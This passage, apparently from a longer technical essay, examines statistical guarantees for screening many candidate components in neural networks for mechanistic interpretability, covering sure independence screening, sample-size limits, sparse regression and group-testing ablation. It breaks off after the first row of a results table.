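The theorem also requires many rounds. If Y has variance 1, the weakest relevant coefficient is 0.1, and the variables are so nearly uncorrelated that both eigenvalue limits are close to 1, iterative screening needs about 1,600 rounds before the guarantee applies. Fan and Lv selected at most 69 variables in their simulations of the cancellation example, so iterative screening needed at most 69 productive rounds there. A worst-case proof often requires more rounds than a typical case needs, but a researcher who stops early cannot claim the guarantee.

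A popular variant can drop variables it selected in earlier rounds. For this variant, Zhang and colleagues proved only that at least one round's selection contains every relevant variable, and the researcher doesn't know which round that is.

Another option is to correct for correlations before ranking, which a method called HOLP does in a single pass. Wang, Leng and Dunson (2015) proved in *On the consistency theory of high dimensional variable screening* that HOLP ranks all relevant variables above all irrelevant ones, whatever the pattern of correlations, if the sample is large enough. The required sample size grows with the fourth power of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the cancellation example with 1,000 variables, that ratio is about 500,000, so the theorem has no practical use there.

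Weng and colleagues retain variables with high scores but do not discard a variable just because its score is low. They put all the low-scoring variables into a joint regression that sets most of their coefficients to zero. This method can find X₄, but it gives up the main advantage of a scan, which is that most candidates need no further work.

### Outcomes other than a linear response

Fan and Lv's proof relies on normal distributions and a linear model, so it does not cover outcomes such as yes/no answers or counts. *Sure Independence Screening in Generalized Linear Models with NP-Dimensionality* (Fan and Song, 2010) extends the approach to generalized linear models, in which a weighted sum of the variables determines the expected outcome through a fixed curve. Logistic regression is the standard example for yes/no outcomes. Fan and Song's scan fits a separate model for each variable and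 ranks the variables by the absolute value of the fitted coefficient.

Fan and Song proved that this one-variable coefficient is zero exactly when the variable has zero covariance with the expected outcome. They also proved that if every relevant variable has a covariance of at least order n^(−κ), then the one-variable coefficient of every relevant variable is also at least of that order. For logistic regression, this holds without assuming normality. So the extension removes much of the second condition but keeps the marginal one. Fan and Song remark that relevant variables are usually correlated with the outcome. This is plausible in many applications, but their theorem does not establish it.

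### Whether the data can confirm the conditions

The marginal condition is hard to check before relying on it, because it concerns only the relevant variables and the researcher doesn't yet know which ones those are. If a million variables have scores near zero, most of them are probably irrelevant, but a few might be relevant variables whose effects cancel, and the researcher can't tell the two kinds apart by their scores.

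Requiring large coefficients does not solve this. Suppose only X₁ and X₂ are relevant and their correlation is r. Then cov(Y, X₁) = β₁ + rβ₂, which is zero whenever β₁ = −rβ₂. For example, if the correlation is 0.1, X₁ scores zero when its coefficient is −1 and that of X₂ is 10. Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009) proved more generally in *Revisiting Marginal Regression* that if any of the relevant variables are correlated with each other, then for any minimum coefficient size, some set of coefficients above that minimum gives a relevant variable a score of exactly zero.

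Genovese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the researcher also observes Y and can rule out exact cancellation if every variable has a clearly nonzero score. This is fair for a short list of variables, but it helps little in a large scan, where nearly all the scores are close to zero anyway.

It would be easier to check a condition on the correlations among the variables, since the researcher can estimate those without knowing which variables are relevant. One might hope that it is enough for the relevant variables to be uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones. But *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) points out that a scan can fail even then, as the example with two relevant variables shows. Wang and colleagues give a condition that does suffice. The largest correlation between any two variables must be below

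1 / (2 × R × s)

where s is the number of relevant variables and R is the ratio of the largest relevant coefficient to the smallest. If s is 100 and R is 10, no two variables may have a correlation above 0.0005. The researcher would need about four million observations just to bring the random error in one estimated correlation down to that size. The limit also depends on s and R, which the researcher does not know.

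This condition is stricter than necessary because it rules out every possible cancellation, even very unlikely ones. The usual defence of scans is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random, but near-cancellation has a positive probability. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studied how much of the range of possible coefficients produces near-zero correlations between variables that do affect each other. In its simulations, this share rose significantly with the number of loops in the causal graph, which are places where two variables have more than one route between them. A transformer has very many such routes, since each layer's output reaches later layers both directly and through the layers in between. This is a reason not to assume that cancellation is rare in transformers, although the simulations did not involve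 neural networks.

### What the guarantee means for one search

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem gives no confidence level for a particular search, because its bound on the probability of a miss contains two unknown constants. The bound is a multiple of exp(−C n^(1−2κ) / log n). Fan and Lv prove that a suitable C exists but do not calculate it, and the multiple is also unknown. With 500 observations and κ = 1/4, n^(1−2κ) / log n is about 3.6, so the exponential is below 0.1% if C is 2 but about 70% if C is 0.1.

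The researcher also can't determine the exponent κ from a single problem, because it describes how effects shrink over a sequence of problems. Suppose the smallest relevant coefficient is 0.1 and there are 10,000 observations. This fits κ = 1/4 with a constant of 1, since 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.1, but it also fits κ = 0 with a constant of 0.1. The two choices imply different shortlist lengths and error rates for the same data.

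Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, explain what is missing by distinguishing two kinds of consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible state of the world, its probability of error tends to zero as the sample grows. The sample size it needs may differ between states and may have no upper limit. A method is uniformly consistent if the worst error probability over all the states tends to zero. A researcher needs uniform consistency to choose a sample size that is large enough whichever state is true, because with pointwise consistency alone the size needed depends on what the researcher is trying to find.

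Uniform consistency requires ruling out near-cancellations as well as exact ones, because the truth can lie arbitrarily close to an exact cancellation. Zhang and Spirtes therefore assume that every nonzero correlation exceeds some fixed size. The constant c in Fan and Lv's marginal condition also rules out near-cancellations, but a researcher must know c to get a numerical guarantee for a particular search. Sample-size formulas with explicit constants need assumptions about the smallest effect too.

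### From regression to neural networks

Like sure independence screening, a scan of a language model ranks candidates by separate scores, on the assumption that only a small share have large effects. The first half of Fan and Lv's proof carries over quite well because it doesn't need a linear model. If the researcher draws the prompts independently and extreme values are rare, all the scores will probably be close to their expected values, and the calculation depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

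The second half does not carry over to networks. In regression, the conditions connect a variable's expected score to its coefficient. For a network, the researcher would need to know that every candidate with a true effect c(n) ≥ θ has an expected score above the cut. The theory of linear regression does not imply this for attribution patching, whose errors come from the curvature of the network and from cancellation inside the gradients. Because the model stays the same size as the researcher adds prompts, the scores settle at fixed values and the ranking stops changing. If a relevant candidate's expected score is below the cut, adding prompts makes the scan more certain to discard it.

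In other ways, the researcher with a network is better off. Fan and Lv usually keep fewer variables than observations because the regression that follows cannot handle more. Activation patching tests each candidate separately, so the length of the shortlist depends on the available compute, not the number of prompts. A researcher can also patch any discarded candidate and compare the result with its score to check directly whether the scan works for that candidate, which a statistician who only observes the variables cannot do.

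Intervening can also reveal a variable hidden by cancellation, because it breaks the correlations that hid the variable. Suppose a researcher could raise X₄ by one unit while holding the other variables fixed. With ρ = 0.5, Y would fall by about 10.6, making the effect of X₄ obvious.

That only works if X₄ does not influence the other variables. Suppose X₄ is correlated with X₁, X₂ and X₃ because it causes them, as a component in an early layer may influence components in later ones. Raising X₄ by one unit then raises each of the three by √ρ. The total change in Y is 3 × 5√ρ − 15√ρ = 0, the same cancellation as before. Activation patching lets the later layers respond, so it measures this total and would also give X₄ an effect of zero.

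## How much data any scan needs

Fan and Lv's theorem gives no sample size for a particular search, because its constants are unknown. A simpler model allows an exact calculation. Suppose that k of the N candidates have a true effect of θ, the others have no effect, and each candidate's score is

score = true effect + noise

The noise has a normal distribution with mean zero, so the score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the scan would equal the true effect.

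A forward pass always gives the same output for the same input, so the noise in a scan comes from the choice of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes a component's effect as a random variable, not a fixed property, because exact effects varied so much from one input to the next. If a component's effect has a standard deviation of σ across prompt pairs, its average over n randomly chosen pairs has a standard error (the typical size of the noise) of σ/√n.

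The examples below assume that θ is one tenth of σ. A component that changes the metric by a fixed amount on 1% of prompts, and not at all on the rest, has an average effect of about σ/10. With 100 prompt pairs, the standard error would equal θ.

### Misses and the length of the shortlist

The researcher keeps every candidate whose score exceeds some cutoff. A higher cutoff makes the shortlist shorter but loses more of the relevant candidates. Let z(p) be the number of standard errors that normal noise exceeds with probability p. If the researcher will let a share f of the irrelevant candidates onto the shortlist, the cutoff is z(f) standard errors above zero. To miss a given relevant candidate with probability of only m, its true effect must lie a further z(m) above the cutoff. The requirement is therefore

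θ / standard error = z(f) + z(m)

If a list has a million candidates, 100 of them relevant, and the scan lets through 1% of the irrelevant ones, the cutoff is 2.33 standard errors. To keep all 100 relevant candidates with 95% probability, the scan must keep each one with 99.95% probability, so their effects must be 3.28 standard errors above the cutoff. The effects must therefore be about 5.6 standard errors in total, which takes about 3,150 prompt pairs. If effects can have either sign and the researcher ranks candidates by absolute score, the required effect rises to 5.9 standard errors.

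Other targets give the following requirements, in standard errors and prompt pairs:

| Irrelevant candidates kept | Approximate shortlist | Keep 90% of relevant ones on average | Keep all 100 with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 2.6 (650 pairs) | 4.6 (2,100 pairs) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.6 (1,300 pairs) | 5.6 (3,150 pairs) |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 4.4 (1,900 pairs) | 6.4 (4,050 pairs) |
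| 0.01% | 200 | 5.0 (2,500 pairs) | 7.0 (4,900 pairs) |

About 99% of the 10,000 candidates on the second shortlist are irrelevant, which is acceptable because the list is meant to be verified. Donoho and Jin (2015) similarly concluded, in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, that when a classifier's useful inputs are rare and weak, the best selection of inputs can have a false discovery rate close to 1.

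In this model, scanning more prompts to shorten the list takes much less compute than verifying a long list. A scan of 3,150 pairs takes about as much compute as 12,600 forward passes. Verification needs new prompts, because an exact test on the old ones would repeat their sampling error. If each test used another 3,150 pairs, verifying 10,000 candidates would take more than 31 million passes. Scanning 4,900 pairs instead of 3,150 would add only 7,000 passes and cut the shortlist to 200 candidates, which would take 630,000 passes to verify. Real scans also have approximation errors, which only verification can remove, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

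Correlations between scores from the same prompts have little effect on how much data a scan needs. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues, 2015) points out that the expected number of errors at a fixed cutoff does not depend on these correlations. The union bound maintains the 95% guarantee under any pattern of correlation, and it raises the required effect only from 5.61 to 5.62 standard errors.

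### How the requirement grows

Suppose the researcher wants to separate the two groups without any error, so that no verification is needed. The cutoff must then lie above the highest irrelevant score and below the lowest relevant one. The probability that normal noise exceeds t standard errors is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among N − k irrelevant candidates, the highest score is therefore near √(2 ln(N − k)) standard errors. By the same reasoning, the lowest of the k relevant scores is about √(2 ln k) standard errors below θ. Perfect separation requires

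θ / standard error > √(2 ln(N − k)) + √(2 ln k)

Butucea and colleagues proved that this threshold is sharp as N and k grow, meaning that no method can reliably find exactly the right set if the effects are smaller. In the example, the threshold is 5.26 + 3.03, or about 8.3 standard errors, which takes about 6,900 prompt pairs. A million candidates is still some way from the theorem's limit. By their formula for finite lists, effects of exactly 8.3 standard errors would lead to 0.19 errors on average, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 8.9 standard errors, or 7,900 pairs.

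The first term, √(2 ln N) for short, accounts for the number of candidates searched, and it rises very slowly. For the 2.7 billion neuron candidates in Chinchilla, with k still at 100, the threshold is 9.6 standard errors. That list is 2,700 times longer than the list of a million, but the scan needs only 35% more prompts, about 9,300 pairs. If the shortlist is held at 10,000, the requirement grows faster, from 3,150 pairs for the million to about 6,000 for Chinchilla, because the scan must exclude a larger share of the candidates. Sample requirements for other guarantees also grow slowly. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), a guarantee covering all 3,840 candidate neurons of an image-recognition network takes only about twice as many samples as a guarantee for one.

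The size of θ matters far more, because the number of prompts needed is proportional to 1/θ². If θ is one hundredth of σ instead of one tenth, the shortlist needs about 315,000 pairs and perfect separation needs about 690,000. Dividing a model more finely can therefore require many more prompts. Having more candidates adds little to the number, but a single neuron usually has a smaller effect than the whole block that contains it.

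Irrelevant candidates are unlikely to all have effects of exactly zero. Butucea and colleagues also treat the case where irrelevant effects can be as high as some θ₀, and show that the number of prompts needed then depends on θ and θ₀ only through the gap θ − θ₀. If many irrelevant candidates have effects of θ/2, the researcher needs four times as many prompts as if those effects were zero. If effects take every value on both sides of θ, there is no gap, and no number of prompts will separate the groups perfectly. A shortlist can still include everything above θ, but it must also include many candidates just below θ.

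The assumption of normal noise also matters more for perfect separation than for a shortlist. The noise in an average over thousands of prompts is usually close to normal at 2.33 standard errors, where the 1% cutoff lies, but it can be much further from normal at 5.26 standard errors, especially for components that act on only a few prompts.

### Detecting effects, finding most of them and finding all

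Weaker effects can be enough if the researcher wants less than perfect separation. The least ambitious aim is to detect that the list contains any relevant candidates, without finding out which they are. A more ambitious one is to find nearly all of them with few false inclusions, so that the total number of errors is a vanishing share of k. The thresholds for the example are far apart:

| Aim | Required effect in standard errors | Example | Prompt pairs |
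|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that relevant candidates exist | √(ln(N/k²)) | 2.1 | 460 |
| Find nearly all, with few false inclusions | √(2 ln((N − k)/k)) | 4.3 | 1,850 |
| Find exactly the right set | √(2 ln(N − k)) + √(2 ln k) | 8.3 | 6,900 |

The detection threshold comes from *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). The formula in the table applies when k is between N^(1/4) and N^(1/2), here about 30 to 1,000. Like Meinshausen and Rice's lower bound, the paper's test, higher criticism, uses the surplus of high scores over the number expected by chance. The test computes this surplus at each of many cutoffs, divides it by the standard deviation of the count under chance alone, and takes the largest result.

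A scan can clearly show that some candidates are relevant without reliably showing which ones. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review includes a simulation with a million scores, of which about 1,000 had effects of 2 standard errors. Across 100 repetitions, the test statistic was clearly higher than in lists with no effects. At a cutoff of 3 standard errors, for instance, about 160 relevant candidates pass in addition to the roughly 1,350 irrelevant ones that pass by chance, a surplus of more than four standard deviations. But a shortlist that admits 1% of the irrelevant candidates would contain only 37% of the relevant ones.

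In the example, when effects are between 2.1 and 4.3 standard errors, a researcher may learn that relevant candidates exist but not which ones they are. Below 2.1, even their existence cannot be reliably detected when the list is long. A negative result from higher criticism is therefore not evidence that the list contains no weak effects.

For the intermediate aim, Takeuchi (2026) proved in *Direct and Converse Theorems in Estimating Signals with Sublinear Sparsity* that the change at the threshold is abrupt in the limit, if all effects are equal and k is small enough relative to N. The squared error per relevant candidate tends to zero above the threshold, while below it no method of estimating the effects does better than setting them all to zero. The change is more gradual with a million candidates, 100 of them relevant. By the formula of Butucea and colleagues, when each effect is 4.3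 standard errors, the cutoff with the fewest errors misses 50 of the relevant candidates and wrongly includes about nine others. When each effect is 6 standard errors, it misses seven and wrongly includes three.

Below the threshold, the scan is still useful, but only because verification follows. In the first table, a shortlist of 10,000 keeps 90% of the relevant candidates at only 3.6 standard errors, but a candidate on that shortlist still has less than a 1% chance of being relevant, so the scores alone don't identify the relevant ones.

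### Limits for sparse regression

So far each candidate has had its own score. A researcher could instead change all the components at once by random amounts, record the output, and repeat this n times. If the effects are additive, this is the linear regression of the previous section, with few nonzero coefficients. Here the researcher chooses the variables, so they can be independent. Information theory then gives lower limits on n that apply to every method of analysis, however much computation it uses.

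Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, considered normally distributed variables with variance 1. Let M be the smallest nonzero coefficient, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Provided that (n − k)M² grows without limit, recovery of the exact set is possible if

n > C × max{ k ln(N/k), ln(N − k)/M² }

and impossible if

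n < C′ × ln(N/k)/M²

where C and C′ are constants that Wainwright did not calculate. When M² is of order 1/k and k is no larger than about √N, both conditions are of order k ln N, so they agree up to a constant factor. The method behind the first condition fits a regression to every possible set of k candidates and picks the best fit. With N = 1,000,000 and k = 100 there are about 10^442 such sets, so the condition describes what the data contain, not what a researcher could compute.

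The impossibility result treats the unknown set as a message that the measurements must transmit. Naming one of 10^442 sets takes about 1,470 bits. If every relevant coefficient is a tenth of the noise, the 100 effects together produce as much variance as the noise does, and one measurement can then carry at most half a bit. Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on any method's accuracy:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (bits received + 1) / (bits needed)

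A researcher gets at most 500 bits of information from 1,000 measurements, so any method names the wrong set at least 66% of the time. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) used this argument in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* to derive conditions with explicit constants. In the example, those conditions require at least about 2,900 measurements. Scoring each variable separately would take about 14,000 to distinguish the relevant variables perfectly from the rest, because the effects of the other relevant variables act as additional noise.

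Their second condition concerns the last relevant candidate. Even if the researcher already knew 99 of the 100 relevant candidates, finding the last one would take about 2,600 measurements. Few possibilities remain, but each measurement carries very little information about a single weak effect. Finding the last candidate can therefore take almost as much data as the whole search. Aksoylar, Atia and Saligrama (2013), in *Sparse Signal Processing with Linear and Nonlinear Observations*, extended this reasoning to many other kinds of measurement, including yes/no tests on groups of candidates.

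These results leave open whether a researcher with too few measurements could at least find part of the set. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, showed that the answer can be no. They assumed that all nonzero coefficients equal 1, that k is well below √N, and that k/σ² is large, where σ² is now the variance of the measurement noise. The critical number of measurements is

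n* = 2k ln(N/k) / ln(1 + k/σ²)

If n is a fixed percentage below n*, no method can recover even a small fixed share of the relevant candidates in the limit of large N. If n is a fixed percentage above it, the best method recovers almost all of them. With 100 relevant coefficients, each equal to the standard deviation of the noise, n* is about 400.

The reason is that n* is the number of bits needed divided by the most that one measurement can carry. To recover the set with barely more than n* measurements, nearly every measurement must carry the maximum. The earlier measurements therefore cannot have revealed any substantial part of the set, because the researcher could then partly predict the later ones, which would carry less. The proof depends on the coefficients being equal. When effects differ in size, the strongest would probably emerge first.

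Finding the relevant set with only n* measurements may also take an impractical amount of computation. The Lasso, a widely used regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, needs about 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1 measurements, or 2,860 in this example. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2026) report in *Price of Quality* that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can succeed between the two thresholds. With 1,000 measurements, the data would determine the relevant set, but nobody would know a practical way to find it. This gap appears when effects are strong. For weak effects (M² of order 1/k), which a scan is most likely to miss, Wainwright found that the Lasso's requirement is of the same order as the theoretical limit.

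Changing all the components at once may push a network far from its normal behaviour, and the individual effects may then no longer add up. A researcher could change only a few at a time, but *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) confirms that more measurements are generally needed when each involves fewer variables.

### Why the scores must be unbiased

All these sample sizes assume an unbiased score, but attribution patching can be biased. Zhang and Wang give an example in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name. Attribution patching underestimates the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its exact effect ranks 7th. A researcher who verified only the top 20 heads in the attribution patching ranking would miss it.

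If the irrelevant heads had expected scores of zero, the researcher could make up for an underestimate of this size by using about 19 (4.4²) times as many prompts. But at least 20 heads with smaller true effects scored higher than this one. If that order reflects the expected scores, adding prompts will not correct it.

Averaging absolute values over prompts, as Kramár and colleagues do, creates a different bias. In the simple model, if effects are normally distributed across prompts, an irrelevant candidate has an expected score of 0.798σ and a relevant one 0.802σ. These scores are so close that telling a small consistent effect from none would take far more prompts than calculated above.

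The sample of prompts can be biased too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If all 3,150 prompt pairs share one template, the scores may be accurate for that template but not for the behaviour in general. Using 30 templates is better, but pairs within each template resemble one another, so the 3,150 pairs can provide much less information than the same number of independent pairs.

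## Testing many candidates at once

Activation patching avoids the bias of gradient-based scores, but testing a million components one at a time would take a million tests. Researchers can run far fewer tests by patching many components in the same run. Replacing 1,000 activations takes about as much compute as replacing one, and if the output stays the same, a single test may be enough to rule out all 1,000.

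Statisticians call this approach group testing. It dates from 1943, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. The disease was rare, so nearly every blood test came back negative. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several recruits and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, so recruits need separate tests only if their pool tests positive.

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) gives √(N/k) as the best pool size for N candidates of which k are relevant. If 100 of a million candidates are relevant, each pool holds 100 candidates, and testing every pool once takes 10,000 tests. At most 100 pools contain a relevant candidate, so testing the members of those pools individually takes at most another 10,000 tests. The total is at most 20,000 tests, 2% of the number needed to test every candidate individually. If every test is correct,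 the procedure finds all the relevant candidates.

### The counting bound and adaptive halving

No scheme can do better than a limit called the counting bound. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results. To identify the relevant set with certainty, every possible set must produce its own pattern. The number of tests must therefore be at least

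log₂(number of ways to choose k candidates from N)

In the example this is about 1,470, the number of bits needed to name one of the previous section's 10^442 sets. With T tests, the chance of naming the right set is at most 2^T divided by the number of sets, so a researcher who stops just ten tests short succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

Dorfman's scheme uses about 14 times as many tests as the bound, because at least 99% of its pools come back negative and a predictable result provides little information. A test provides the most information when both results are about equally likely. Adaptive halving comes closer to this by choosing each pool in the light of earlier results:

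1. Test all the candidates in a set together. If the result is negative, clear them all and stop.
2. If it is positive, test one half of the set.
3. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, the other half must contain a relevant candidate, so continue with the other half.
4. Keep halving until one candidate is left. It must be relevant.
5. Remove that candidate from the original set and return to step 1.

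Finding one relevant candidate among a million takes up to 20 halvings, so finding all 100 takes about 2,100 tests. The early tests in each round are wasteful, because half a million candidates will almost certainly include a relevant one. Dividing the list into 100 sets of 10,000 and searching each set separately takes fewer tests. Finding each relevant candidate then takes at most 15 tests, and each set needs one more to confirm that nothing is left in it. The total is at most 1,600, within 9% of the counting bound.

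Halving also works when the researcher doesn't know k, which the procedures for controlling the missed proportion had to estimate. A poor guess at k lengthens the search but does not cause misses, because the search of each set ends only when a test of all its remaining candidates is negative.

### COMP and DD

With halving, the researcher has to wait for each result before choosing the next pool. With a fixed design, they choose all the pools in advance and can run the tests in parallel. A simple design puts each candidate in each pool at random with probability 1/k. In the example, a pool contains about 10,000 candidates, and 37% of pools contain no relevant ones.

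COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) and DD (definite defectives) are two simple methods for reading the results. COMP clears every candidate that appears in a negative test and reports all the others. DD clears the same candidates, then reports a candidate only if it is the only one left uncleared in some positive test, which proves that it caused the positive result.

Aldridge and colleagues illustrate both methods with seven candidates and five tests, here with letters for the candidates:

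| Test | Candidates in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, F | Negative |
| 2 | A, B, D, G | Positive |
| 3 | A, E | Negative |
| 4 | B, C, E, F | Positive |
| 5 | A, C, D, F | Positive |

Tests 1 and 3 clear A, C, E and F, so COMP reports B, D and G. Only B remains uncleared in test 4, and only D in test 5, so DD reports B and D. These tests cannot show whether G is relevant, because it appears only in test 2, and B and D already explain that test's positive result.

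If the tests are free of error, COMP never misses a relevant candidate, because it clears only candidates that appear in a negative test, and every pool containing a relevant candidate tests positive. Running too few tests leaves more irrelevant candidates on the list but never removes a relevant one. Under the same condition, DD never reports an irrelevant candidate, but it can miss relevant ones.

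COMP therefore suits a scan whose survivors will be verified. In the example, COMP needs about 3,750 tests to clear all but about one of the irrelevant candidates. A researcher who can verify the survivors could stop after 2,500 tests, when about 104 irrelevant candidates remain alongside the 100 relevant ones. Testing those 204 separately would identify the exact set after about 2,700 tests in total. A fixed design would need at least 8,800 tests to guarantee that COMP clears every irrelevant candidate, whichever 100 are relevant.

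Avoiding misses can take more tests than avoiding false reports. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (McMorrow and Scarlett, 2025) compares the two aims for very long lists when all tests are chosen in advance. If at least √N of the N candidates are relevant (1,000 in a million), producing a short list that includes every relevant candidate takes about 1.44 times as many tests as the counting bound. Producing a list with no false reports that omits only a vanishing share of the relevant candidates takes no more tests than the bound, though the method that achieves this requires an impractical amount of computation. If fewer than about N^0.41 candidates are relevant (roughly 280 in a million), the difference disappears.

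All these savings depend on relevant candidates being rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when at least 36.9% of the candidates are relevant, no adaptive scheme that must be certain of its answer can beat testing them one at a time. Lowering θ makes more candidates count as relevant, so pooling saves less.

### When tests can be wrong

A pooled test of a language model uses a sample of prompts, so its result can be wrong, and COMP discards a relevant candidate after a single false negative. In the design with 2,500 tests, each relevant candidate is in about 25 pools. If 1% of the tests that should be positive come back negative, COMP loses about 22 of the 100 relevant candidates. If 5% do, it loses about 71. Adding tests increases these losses, because each one is another chance to discard a relevant candidate by mistake.

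False positives do less harm to COMP, since they only leave more candidates to verify. DD can go wrong with either kind of error. A false positive can make an irrelevant candidate look like the only possible cause of a result, and a false negative can do the same by clearing the real cause.

Under noisy COMP, a candidate can have some negative results without being cleared. If 5% of all results are wrong, about 5% of a relevant candidate's pools come back negative, compared with 38% for an irrelevant candidate. The researcher sets a cutoff between these two percentages and clears only the candidates above it. A formula in Aldridge and colleagues' book gives about 11,800 tests for the example, roughly three times as many as COMP needs without noise. The guarantee also becomes probabilistic instead of absolute, because a relevant candidate can still exceed the cutoff by chance.

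Noise raises the minimum for every method. If each result is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others, a test provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The minimum of 1,470 tests then rises to about 1,600 with 1% errors, 2,060 with 5% and 2,940 with 11%. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (Chen and Scarlett, 2024) derives the exact number of tests required on very long lists for two common random designs. Its method of reading the results compares every possible set of k candidates, and Chen and Scarlett know of no efficient method that needs as few tests. Noise increases the number of tests even more when relevant candidates are common. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a fixed share of the list is relevant, the number of tests must grow in proportion to N ln N, which is more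 than one test per candidate for a long enough list.

These results assume that errors are independent across tests. Repeating a test on the same prompts repeats any error, and pools that share prompts may also share errors. The researcher would have to draw new prompts for each test to satisfy the assumption.

That can require many forward passes when θ is small. If θ is one tenth of the standard deviation across prompts, as in the previous section's examples, a test needs about 1,080 prompt pairs to distinguish an effect of θ from zero with a 5% error rate in each direction, even if a pool's effect varies no more than a single component's. The minimum of 2,060 tests would then take at least 2.2 million forward passes. An unbiased gradient-based scan followed by verification of 200 candidates took about 650,000. Pooling therefore saves no computation over a good scan here, but it does not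 rely on accurate gradients.

### What pooled ablation requires of a network

To ablate a component is to overwrite its activation. In a pooled ablation, the researcher overwrites a whole group and calls the result positive if the effect is at least θ. This behaves like Dorfman's blood test only if a group tests positive exactly when it contains a relevant candidate. A network has to meet two conditions for this to hold:

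- **No masking:** every group that contains a relevant candidate has an effect of at least θ.
- **Separation:** every group without a relevant candidate has an effect below θ.

Additive effects can violate both conditions. Suppose θ is 0.1 and a pool contains two components with effects of +0.3 and −0.3. The pool's total effect is zero, so the researcher clears two relevant components. If another pool contains 100 components with effects of 0.002 each, its total effect is 0.2, so it tests positive even though none of them is relevant.

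Masking causes misses, whereas a failure of separation mainly wastes tests. If every pool in Dorfman's scheme tested positive, the researcher would have to test all million candidates separately after the 10,000 pools. One way to rule out masking is to assume monotonicity, meaning that adding components to a group never reduces its effect. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also bases its guarantees for circuit discovery on a property it calls circuit monotonicity.

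An experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how much a group's effect can differ from those of its members. A trained transformer scored 84.3% on a test. Ablating any one of four attention heads in its first layer left the score between 59.6% and 83.1%, but ablating all four reduced it to 15.1%. The four separate losses add up to 37 percentage points, while the joint loss is 69. Ablating four other heads from the same layer left the score at 84.7%, so the joint loss was not just a result of ablating four heads at once. If θ were 30 points, the group would test positive although none of its members was relevant. The positive result would still be informative, since the heads matter together. A later section covers components that single tests cannot reveal.

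### Contrastive hierarchical ablation

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) applied group testing to language models in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* and compared the results with exhaustive single ablations. They used three open models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that an MLP block outputs, not one of the neurons inside the block.

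Their main task was arithmetic with whole numbers up to 299, where each answer is right or wrong. They searched separately for neurons whose ablation turns right answers wrong and for those whose ablation turns wrong answers right. They measured an ablation's effect by its flip rate, the share of prompts on which it changes the outcome. Each search counts changes in only one direction, so effects on different prompts cannot cancel, but neurons can still counteract each other on the same prompt.

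The researchers also split the prompts by a simple rule that helps predict whether the model succeeds, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3. They measured the flip rate separately for prompts that fit the rule and prompts that don't, and used the higher rate. They counted a neuron as relevant if this rate was at least 0.2.

The search treats each layer separately:

1. Ablate all the candidate neurons in the layer together, replacing each with its average value while the model generates its answer.
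2. Count the flips on up to 64 prompts of each kind. From each count, calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest flip rate still compatible with the data at 97.5% confidence.
3. If both bounds are below 0.2, discard the whole group.
4. Otherwise, split the group in two and test both parts in the same way.
5. When a group has only one neuron left and its higher bound is at least 0.2, add that neuron to the results.

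With 64 prompts of each kind, the search discards a group only if ablating it flips at most six of either kind, or about 9%. Seven flips give an upper bound of about 0.21, so the search continues. The same rule applies to single neurons, so some neurons in the results may have true flip rates below 0.2.

Sovrano and colleagues expected strong neurons to remain visible in large groups, a pattern they call overtopping. For example, when they ablated a group of 475 neurons in one early layer of Qwen2-7B, at most 1% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with at most 3% when they ablated just one of those neurons.

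They also proved that the search reaches every relevant neuron with probability at least 1 − α, provided that there is no masking in any group the search could test and the error probabilities of all the confidence bounds add up to no more than α. Under the second condition, with probability at least 1 − α, none of the calculated bounds is below the true flip rate of its group. Each relevant neuron belongs to a chain of ever smaller groups, from the whole layer down to the neuron itself. Without masking, every group in the chain has a true flip rate of at least 0.2, so its bound is also at least 0.2 and the search never discards it.

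Unlike the sure screening theorem, this result gives a numerical confidence level for a single search and contains no unknown constants. But the researcher has to know that there is no masking.

### What the search found and missed

For one rule per model and direction, Sovrano and colleagues ablated every candidate neuron separately to find the relevant ones. The table shows how many of these the group search found, out of the total. The last row also includes results for a second task.

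| Model and direction | Ablations used, as a share of exhaustive testing | All relevant neurons | Flip rate 0.2 to 0.3 | Flip rate 0.3 to 0.5 | Flip rate 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, right to wrong | 1.96% | 120/160 | 51/87 | 21/25 | 48/48 |
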